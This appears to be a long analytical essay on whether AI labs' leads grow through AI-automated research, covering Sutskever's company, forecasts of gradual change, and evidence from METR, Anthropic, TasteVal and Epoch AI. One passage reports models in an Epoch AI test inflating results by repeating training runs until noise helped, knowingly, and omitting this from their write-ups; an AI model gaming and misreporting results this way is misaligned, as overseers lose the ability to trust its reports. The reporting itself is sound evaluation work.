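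Several outsiders know something about the research. Nvidia, which also supplies most of the company's competitors, examined it before investing. Globes lists Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, among the shareholders. Confidentiality agreements presumably limit what either can pass on, but staff who leave are harder to control. Calcalist described Meta's months of "raiding rivals for talent" in 2025. Sutskever said Meta took only Gross from his company, but it has only about 50 employees, so one departing researcher could take much of its knowledge with them.

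The general direction of Safe Superintelligence's research is not secret. Sutskever talked to Patel about continual learning, and Globes reported speculation that the company's model can update itself while it reads. Hassabis had named continual learning in January as an advance the field might need. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes a new company with the same aim and says that models' tendency to forget old knowledge as they learn is "totally curable". A rival may therefore be able to find its own solution without stealing anything from Safe Superintelligence.

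Gradual release makes secrecy even harder. If the company shows people early versions, as Sutskever now favours, rivals will learn that the approach works before he has finished scaling it.

#### Rivals that don't find it first

A simple model shows how automated research affects the odds. Suppose discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* a year in one lab and *b* a year in another. The chance that the first lab makes the discovery before the second is:

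a / (a + b)

If Safe Superintelligence's experiments are as promising as a rival's but the rival runs five times as many, Safe Superintelligence has about a 17% chance of finding the idea first. If Sutskever's judgement makes each of its experiments three times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to about 38%. It falls to about 23% if AI tools then double the rival's rate, but returns to 38% if Safe Superintelligence gets the same benefit from the coding agents it can buy. Having several rivals of that size would lower the chance further.

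The timing looks bad for Sutskever. He expects a human-like learner in late 2030 at the earliest, while Clark thinks it more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If both are right, the large labs will have about two years to search for the missing idea with fully automated researchers before the earliest date Sutskever expects the learner to be built.

However, Sutskever's diagnosis gives a reason to doubt this. If models generalise badly, automated researchers may be good at improving familiar methods but poor at finding a new one. In that case, the weakness he wants to fix also protects him from rivals' tools. Clark and Hassabis both said in the first half of 2026 that AI had not yet shown this kind of creativity, though that was before the autumn's models came out. But even AI without much creativity can help by testing human researchers' ideas faster,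 and the large labs employ many more researchers than Safe Superintelligence does.

Sutskever's bet therefore conflicts with the strongest version of the leaders' claim, in which their tools let them find every important advance first. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which the leading labs keep extending their lead with existing methods until somebody finds a better approach. Much of that lead would then matter less. But once the leading labs had worked out the new method, they could run it on far larger computers than Safe Superintelligence has, so Sutskever's company could find the method first and soon fall behind.

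## Whether forecasts of gradual change contradict the claims about a growing lead

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have each said that AI will take years to change the economy and daily life. These forecasts are mostly compatible with their remarks about self-improving AI, because research inside a lab can speed up enormously while hospitals, factories and courts change slowly. The forecasts do conflict with the claim that a lead in AI will soon give whoever holds it power over everyone else.

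### How fast they expect the world to change

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei assumed that a "country of geniuses" already existed in a data centre and asked what it could achieve in the next 5 to 10 years. He rejected both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He argued that more intelligence does little for a project that is held up by something else, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes.

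He listed five things that could do so:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments are hard to change, and clinical trials have legal requirements.
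- **Physical laws.** Chips can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with laboratory tests.

His forecast is gradual only compared with an overnight transformation. He thought AI might help defeat most diseases within those 5 to 10 years, and wrote in a footnote that this was probably close to the fastest change society could absorb "without extreme turbulence". He also suggested the economy might grow 10–20% a year. At 20%, it would double in just under four years, a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. At 10%, doubling would take about seven years.

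In February 2026, in Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei summed up his view as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". He described two steep curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their use in the economy. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years after the "country of geniuses", or at most five. He also worried that growth might reach 50% a year in Silicon Valley and hardly change elsewhere.

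Hassabis told WIRED in June 2025 that the full effects of AGI might take another decade or more. According to the Chinese news site The Paper, he said at Stanford a year later that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, a century of change in a decade. Amodei has used almost the same phrase. So they roughly agree about how long the change will take, and both expect it to be large.

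Altman's forecast in *The Gentle Singularity* is mainly about how change will feel to the people living through it, which he thought would be "impressive but manageable". He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", as when people who were amazed that AI could write a good paragraph soon wanted to know when it would write a novel. He expected the social contract to change bit by bit, and the changes to add up to "something big" after a few decades. But he also imagined that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and start colonising space the next.

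### Three tests, and a worked example

Three tests help decide whether a forecast like these contradicts a claim about leads:

1. *Subject:* Are both about the same thing, or is one about research in a lab and the other about the use of AI outside it?
2. *Date:* Did the speaker believe both at the same time, or change their mind in between?
3. *Speed:* Does the claim need a fast takeoff, or only a lead that grows faster than leakage shrinks it?

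Suppose two labs are three months apart, and AI research starts to run ten times as fast at both. Before the speedup, the follower needed 57% more compute than the leader to train an equally good model. After three months at the new pace, it needs about 88 times as much as the leader, if none of the leader's advances leak.

Each lab also uses its AI to design a drug. This used to take nine years: two for research, five for clinical trials, one for the regulator's approval and one before hospitals agreed to buy the drug. Research that runs ten times as fast takes about ten weeks instead of two years, but the other seven years stay the same, so the total falls by only a fifth, to 7.2 years. Patients get the follower's drug three months after the leader's, so they would have little reason to suspect that one lab was now far ahead of the other.

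Companies that buy AI could miss the change too. If a company needs a year to put a new model through its legal and security reviews, the model it uses will be ten years of research behind the leader's newest one, measured at the old pace. The two labs are only two and a half such years apart, so even the follower's latest model is far better than anything the company's staff have used.

AI might also shorten some of the later stages. Patel pointed out that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work, so using AI to design better drugs would reduce the years wasted on failures.

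Slow adoption can also hold back the leader. If customers take years to buy, the money for more chips arrives late, which Amodei gave as his reason for not ordering far more compute. Gradual change therefore weakens the loop in which better models bring in sales that pay for more chips, but it has much less effect on the loop in which a lab uses its own AI for research.

### Verdicts on each pair

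| Forecast of gradual change | Claim about speed or leads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2026: adoption is fast, but not infinitely fast | Better coding models give an advantage that is gradually growing (same interview) | Compatible |
| Amodei, 2024: outside limits will matter more than AI that builds AI | The leader may gain a "runaway advantage" (January 2026) | In real tension, except perhaps in hacking and war |
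| Hassabis, June 2025: full effects may take a decade or more | A lead of a few days might become a chasm (same interview) | Compatible |
| Hassabis, June 2025: the same | Three or four labs are pulling away (April 2026) | Compatible |
| Altman, June 2025: the singularity happens "bit by bit" | AI might do a decade of research in a month (same essay) | Compatible on leads, but in tension about daily life |
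| Altman, June 2025: the same | AI needs limits, and the world is not prepared for it (2026) | Changed view of how fast AI is improving |

Sutskever also expects economic growth to vary from place to place. This forecast doesn't contradict any claim of his about a growing lead, because he argued against a lasting lead.

Amodei's two remarks to Patel pass all three tests. He made them in the same conversation, and he explicitly separated what models can do from how quickly people adopt them. The snowball effect he describes also requires only a speed-up that rivals can't fully copy, not a sudden takeoff.

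Amodei's 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with what he wrote later. In a footnote, he accepted that AI would probably help create more powerful AI, but thought the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine" because extra intelligence has diminishing returns. But he was discussing science outside AI, and he still expected AI itself to get smarter quickly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned that each generation of AI could design the next, so that the current leader "may be able to increase their lead" and become difficult to catch.

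The difference in subject removes only part of the conflict. If extra intelligence has diminishing returns, a follower with somewhat weaker AI should get nearly the same gains in health and wealth as the leader. For example, two countries might both have a cure for a disease and be waiting for trials to finish, even if one had much smarter AI. The lead would matter a great deal only if the two sides were competing at something where the smarter one wins, and Amodei's examples are mostly military. He may also have come to expect more from self-improvement, since by January AI was writing much of Anthropic's code.

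Hassabis's claim about a chasm requires an extremely fast takeoff, but only in AI. Slow change in factories would not stop an AI system from rewriting its own code. His later claim about three or four labs requires only that outsiders copy the leading group more slowly than it improves.

He now expects AGI sooner than he did before. Kanchwala reported in *It's Soon* in October 2026 that he expected it within two to three years. The Paper put his previous estimate at three to five. If the full effects still take another decade after AGI arrives, they will come around 2039.

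Altman's case for gradual change depends on progress doubling at regular intervals. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true if the doubling time is constant, because each year then brings the same percentage growth as the last. The curve looks the same from every point on it, and people who coped with last year's change can expect to cope with this year's. But the argument fails if automating AI research makes each doubling take less time than the one before. Completing a decade of research in a month would be an abrupt change for anyone used to the old pace.

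Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, made a similar objection more bluntly. He could not understand how Altman could expect robots within a few years and superintelligence by 2035, and still think people would mostly carry on as usual. Altman had assured readers that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people already did those things in 1000 BCE. His criticism is fair, but it concerns daily life. Altman did not claim in his essay that one lab would pull away from the others.

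Altman has since become more alarmed about the pace of progress. In February 2026, Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* reported that developments inside the leading labs were faster than he had anticipated. In July he still expected superintelligence to be "hugely positive" for the world (Fortune, 2026). By September he was looking for a "narrow middle path" between moving too quickly and letting too much power accumulate (Hindustan Times, *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*, 2026).

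He does not seem to have changed his mind about adoption. SiliconANGLE put some of his 2026 remarks under the heading "Impact will be huge, but slower to arrive". In September he told the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that OpenAI's Codex could probably do three months of a start-up's work in 17 minutes. Prokerala's *AI cuts three months of work to 17 minutes* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "The world is not caught up with what this is going to mean." Taken literally, that is about 1,800 times faster, assuming 40-hour weeks. No economy has grown at close to that rate, so either the world has yet to adapt to these tools or writing the software was only a small part of what a start-up does.

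### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Patel told Amodei, "I feel like diffusion is cope." He suspected that people in AI talk about diffusion to avoid admitting what their models can't do. He argued that a company should find it easier to take on an AI than a person, because an AI can read all of the company's messages in minutes and share what it learns with every other copy. An employer can also copy an AI that has already worked well, whereas every new employee is a risk. Yet companies around the world pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel implied that employers would adopt AI faster if it could do those jobs.

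Amodei replied with the example of Claude Code. Any developer can set it up easily, but large companies adopt it months later than individual programmers and start-ups. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and their leaders have to decide it is worth, say, $50 million. Managers then have to explain it to the people below them and introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. He also denied using slow adoption to hide the models' lack of ability. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," he said, adding that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know.

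The reply shows that even a product that works can face delays. It doesn't show how much of AI's limited effect on other jobs comes from such delays rather than from missing abilities. Patel thought the main missing ability was learning on the job. He said he still hired people for simple text tasks because he could not teach a model his preferences over several months.

His objection matters for leads because the two explanations have different implications for AI research. If paperwork slows AI down outside the labs, research inside them can still advance rapidly, because a lab can quickly approve its own tools. But if the problem is that models can't learn on the job, they may also be poor researchers, in which case both the economy and the labs will change slowly.

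Patel himself gave a reason why research might still go faster than other work. A programmer's files record most of what a newcomer needs to know, so a model can read them instead of spending months learning. Few other jobs have such a record, but AI research also involves work other than programming.

### Why a lead that brings power needs fast effects

Amodei's warning about a runaway advantage is part of an argument about conquest. He wrote that if one country's military owned a "country of geniuses", his term for powerful AI, and no other country had an equivalent, it would constantly outsmart the others, as in "a war between humans and mice". He imagined swarms of millions or billions of armed drones, and thought AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines.

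Most of the limits he listed in 2024 apply to armies too. Someone has to build the drones, and a navy needs sensors in the sea as well as clever analysis to find a submarine. If a new weapon takes five years to get from an AI's design to the battlefield, a rival one year behind has plenty of time to respond. Anyone who expects AI to take a decade to transform industry but only months to transform warfare has to explain the difference.

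Part of the explanation is that governments at war can ignore rules that bind drug companies. A dictator can skip public consultation and procurement review, which removes the delays people cause, but steel, chips and explosives still take time to produce.

Hacking is a better explanation, because an attacker uses existing computers and networks and needs nobody's approval. Amodei told Patel that at some point one side might find that "every computer system is transparent" to it, unless the other side had an equally good defence. He also feared that hackers could blind the satellites that detect nuclear launches, which would weaken deterrence without anyone building a new weapon.

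Slow adoption makes this danger worse. Suppose the leader's AI finds serious flaws in the software that runs power stations. A rival three months behind will soon have AI that can find and repair the same flaws, but if its power companies take a year to install the repairs, they remain exposed for most of that year. The leader's own power companies may be just as slow, in which case the leader has three months of superiority, after which each side can attack the other.

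Gradual adoption also weakens Christiano's argument that the owner of the strongest AI would face a world already transformed by slightly weaker AI. The argument works if people adopt AI about as fast as labs improve it. If labs improve AI in months but people take years to adopt it, rival labs will still have recent models, but most governments, companies and armies will rely on much older ones.

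Altman's scenario of October 2026, in which one company stops all the others, has the same requirement. The company would have to disable its rivals' chips, or get a government to do so, before they could defend themselves, and nobody could do that gradually. Altman described the scenario to oppose it, so he did not contradict his own forecast. But someone who thought it *likely* could hardly also expect a gentle singularity.

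### Do they tell different audiences different things?

A more cynical explanation is that the leaders stress urgency to investors and legislators while reassuring the public. Amodei has been open about wanting urgency. He called his January essay an attempt "to jolt people awake", and he told Patel that he wanted policymakers and national security officials to read it so that they might act faster. Mowshowitz thought Altman's essay amounted to telling people not to worry and not to regulate him. He quoted the commentator Daniel Faggella, who didn't blame Altman because "the incentives make it hard to say otherwise".

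Amodei's emphasis depends on what he is arguing for. In January, he warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and wrote that slow diffusion would "merely buy us time". In February, when explaining why Anthropic had not bought more chips, he treated the same delay as long enough to ruin a company. Both claims can be true, because two years is not long for a worker who has to find a new profession but is very long for a company paying for a data centre it can't fill.

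Altman's remarks in 2026 don't divide so neatly by audience. In February he said publicly that the pace of development was "stressful and anxiety-inducing". In September, just before speaking at a summit, he told Axios that he didn't want to "go too doomer" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Onstage he called OpenAI "pragmatic centrists" who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. On December 1, Webindia123's *I love people more* (2026) reported that he wanted limits on how much smarter than people AI could become. A day later, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported that he predicted OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

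Both messages were public that week. They are consistent, since a technology can be wonderful and still need limits. Both may also serve OpenAI, because each implies that its models are extraordinarily powerful.

Hassabis wants governments to feel urgency, though not necessarily to pass a law soon. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* covered his appeal to use the "precious window before AGI arrives". But in October, according to The Paper, he said that the wrong regulation was worse than none, and that legislators who hurried before they understood the technology would almost certainly get it wrong.

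Comparing the figures a leader gives different audiences is more revealing than comparing the tone. Amodei gave policymakers and podcast listeners much the same dates for powerful AI. Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, which Patel saw as a possible mismatch with those dates. He asked why Anthropic would not spend every dollar on making the AI even better if it expected a country of geniuses by then.

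Amodei answered that an AI lab's profit depends mostly on how well it predicts demand. He used a simplified example in which a lab spends half its compute on research and half on serving customers. Raising the research share to 70% would give it 1.4 times the research compute, but he thought that would improve the model only slightly. This explains how a lab could make a profit while expecting rapid progress. It also implies that a modest advantage in research compute brings little benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small leads compound.

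Mark Riedl and Noah Giansiracusa suspect hype rather than inconsistency. Scientific American, which reported their doubts in June 2026, noted that Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI came soon after the company's share filing and a funding round that valued it at nearly $1 trillion. Two months earlier, Anthropic had declined to release a model publicly because it was too good at finding software flaws. To a sceptic, such announcements can also serve as advertisements. Anthropic did not respond when the magazine asked whether it had overstated what its systems can do.

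Some of the labs' statements are poor advertising. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. A motive to exaggerate also doesn't establish whether the labs are exaggerating, or by how much.

Giansiracusa's argument about the evidence is stronger than the argument about motives. Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its systems, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Giansiracusa thought these figures showed that the technology was helpful, not that it was "a great leap". Amodei had said something similar four months before. When Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate code for machines, already write all the lines a computer runs, Amodei agreed that the share of code written by AI was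 "a very weak criterion" for productivity. He put more trust in the new models that Anthropic launched every few months.

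## How to check whether AI has sped up AI research

Automating research can't give a lab a lead unless it makes research faster. The labs have published many figures to show that it has, but most of them measure something narrower, such as how much code engineers produce. The figures that are easiest to collect are the weakest evidence, and outsiders can seldom check the strongest, which is how fast a lab's own models improve. Many of the figures below come from Anthropic's June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*, which is fairly open about how the company got them.

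### Share of code written by AI

Anthropic credited Claude with 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. At Google, AI wrote 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

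These percentages measure how much of the code AI wrote, not how much time it saved. If an engineer spends the morning explaining a task to an AI and the afternoon checking the result, the AI has written all of the code but may have saved the engineer only an hour.

Google DeepMind also measured how much help the AI needed. In September 2026, AI wrote most of the code in 91.3% of the lab's code changes, the Chinese site 凤凰网 reported, but only 11.9% of changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The remaining 88% are very mixed, because the measure counts three short corrections the same as rewriting a core module by hand.

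Coding is also only part of AI research. Epoch AI has divided a frontier lab's research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI can automate it. A lab could automate all of its coding and still depend on people for much of the rest.

### Code per engineer

Anthropic produced eight times as much code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

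Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. When code takes less effort to produce, engineers also ask for code that they would not have bothered to write before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

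A similar rise has happened outside the labs. Programmers made about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. The increase probably doesn't mean that programmers became 14 times as productive.

### Staff estimates

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes work that people do only because it now takes little effort.

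However, people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. It cited research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR also ran the trial that Patel raised with Amodei, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. That trial used data from February to June 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but could not get a reliable answer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who refused gained the most from AI, the trial would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

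In a later pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR avoided the first problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it was about 1.8 times as fast.

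That is a large gain from replacing one model with another. But the pilot used only one task, and success on it was easy to measure. METR also counted only the hours people actively worked, excluding any time an agent spent working alone.

### Scores on set research tasks

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

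The 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the code that Anthropic uses for its own large training runs, so the figure does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative because both models started from the same code.

In that test, Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success. To test whether Claude could judge what to do next, Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

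Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice was poor. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision belonged to one of these two groups, researchers would have to choose poorly more than about 68% of the time for Mythos Preview to make the better choice in most decisions (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). Researchers at a leading lab probably choose poorly less often than that. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can tell which of its suggestions are good.

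#### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested judgement separately from coding skill. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks covered areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and each had a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget but could not use AI to design experiments. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

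The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that efficiency, if an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach some score, the model would need about 17. Claude Opus 5.5 also cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Since December 2025, the compute efficiency of the best models on these tasks has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The two trends can differ because scores tend to rise quickly at first and then level off. A model may match the expert's final score in half the time and then improve little in the remaining hours. Only 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts improved after the first 30 hours.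 Quoting only the three-month doubling makes progress look much faster than it is by the second measure.

The tasks were easier to check than most research at a frontier lab, because the models could get a reliable score within minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without the scoring function. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the comparison without scoring puts the model at a disadvantage.

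Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions. Most combined or adjusted published methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't contain one either, so the result doesn't show that the models are less inventive than people. The tasks may not require much invention.

One of their smaller experiments bears on whether AI labour can replace experimental compute. They made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, and it became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute. The confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the effect is real, a lab short of chips for experiments can partly make up for it by having its AI think more, though thinking also uses chips.

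### Open-ended research

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, in which Claude agents did nearly all of the research. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using $18,000 of compute.

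The agents worked for a combined 800 hours. If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents spent ten times as long on the problem. People also chose the question and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The project is strong evidence that agents can search for solutions on their own when they have a clear score to improve, but weaker evidence that they can produce results a lab would use.

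In October, Epoch AI set a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The test was whether a model could discover something as good as a recent human method that it had never seen. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

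On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower and achieved only 15% for equal training time. Epoch AI's full report put Fable 5's result at 2%, practically no improvement. Sol also seems to have achieved its gain by copying older methods.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. People have to check any result they can't trust, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

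Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data but still did not match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea rather than coming up with one.

The test sets a high bar, however, because a published method is one that worked, and many researchers try ideas that never lead to a paper. An ordinary researcher with 3,000 hours of GPU time might well have failed too.

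In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may favour their own approach. But they know the subject unusually well, and they did not have to reduce the quality of the research to a single score. In a companion post on AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify, and so give an incomplete picture of whether AI can do research.

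The results from November 2026 support the same conclusion. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 50% reliability. According to Anthropic, that length had been doubling about every four months, from four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two years later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI for METR to use. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

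In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which score highest on its capabilities index.

### The pace of a lab's own models

These measures cover only parts of the research process. If AI has sped up research as a whole, a lab's models should improve faster than they used to.

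Two assessments from autumn 2026 looked for signs that AI had sped up AI research and reached different conclusions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

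METR studied Anthropic in October, with access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

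AI accounts for only part of the doubling, since a lab can also improve faster by adding chips or staff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. If that means 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. That speedup is far larger than the 15–20% Amodei estimated in February, but it depends on a guess about AI's share of an acceleration whose size is also uncertain.

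Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it had seen far more than any other outsider. But it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

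The acceleration is also much harder to see without unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raises the estimated acceleration on a capability index from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

METR's finding surprised many forecasters, including some of its own staff. Lifland and his co-authors had expected less acceleration by this date. They now all think AI able to replace a lab's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. Anthropic said in its November filing that it might imminently meet the threshold of "dramatic acceleration." Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already crossed it.

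### From faster coding to faster research

Large gains in coding can produce a much smaller gain overall. Suppose that before AI, a research project took 100 days, of which researchers spent 40 writing and debugging code, 10 reviewing it, 25 running experiments, and 25 choosing questions and interpreting results. These figures are invented, and real projects vary widely.

Now suppose AI makes coding four times as fast, in line with the median answer in Anthropic's poll. Coding takes 10 days instead of 40. There is more code to check, as Anthropic has found, so review takes 15 days instead of 10.

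| Stage | Before AI | Coding 4× as fast | Experiments also 2.3× as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 40 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Reviewing code | 10 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Running experiments | 25 days | 25 days | 11 days |
| Choosing questions and interpreting results | 25 days | 25 days | 25 days |
| Total | 100 days | 75 days | 61 days |
| Overall speed-up | – | 1.33× | 1.64× |

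Making coding four times as fast makes the project only 1.33 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other stages would still take 65 days, which limits the project's speed-up to 1.54 times (Amdahl's law). To reach METR's figure of 1.7, AI would have to speed up other stages too.

The last column adds Opus 5.5's result on TasteVal, where it needed less than half as much compute as the experts. If a lab's own experiments became that much more efficient, the project would be 1.64 times as fast. That assumption is optimistic because a lab's experiments are larger and harder to score than TasteVal's.

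When a lab's research speeds up, the rate at which its models improve rises by less, because some of the improvement comes from extra chips. Suppose three quarters of the improvement normally comes from better methods and the rest from a growing supply of chips. If research becomes 1.64 times as fast and the supply of chips grows as before, the models improve 0.75 × 1.64 + 0.25, or 1.48, times as fast.

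The same example helps explain how research can get faster even when models fail at open-ended research. In the last column, people still choose the questions and interpret the results, but the project is well over one and a half times as fast as before. If Clark is right that research rarely needs brilliant ideas, AI that can't invent a new training method can still speed up the ordinary work, though it can't take over the whole process.

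### Can Google DeepMind and METR both be right?

They assessed different companies, and Anthropic may have gained more from AI. It may also have used stronger internal models for its research than Google did at the time.

A moderate speed-up is also hard to detect. Suppose a lab's best model normally gains 12 points a year on some capability index. If AI makes progress 30% faster, the bottom of METR's range, the model gains 7.8 points in six months instead of 6. A single unusually good or bad release could hide that 1.8-point difference. Google DeepMind's finding is therefore consistent with a small speed-up or none, but a doubling would be hard to miss over the same period.

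The word "significant" also matters, because AI can give a lab's researchers useful help every day without reaching the lab's threshold for speeding up research. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets thresholds for how far AI automates and accelerates AI research. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Argon lists both as not reached. A lab may also prefer not to find that it has crossed a threshold if that finding would oblige it to add safeguards.

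If Anthropic has doubled its pace while Google DeepMind's has barely changed, Anthropic has sped up more than a rival, as a lab must for a speed-up to widen its lead. But the two assessments used different indexes and different evidence, and much of METR's evidence is secret, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much Anthropic has gained on Google.

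## How to check whether leads have grown

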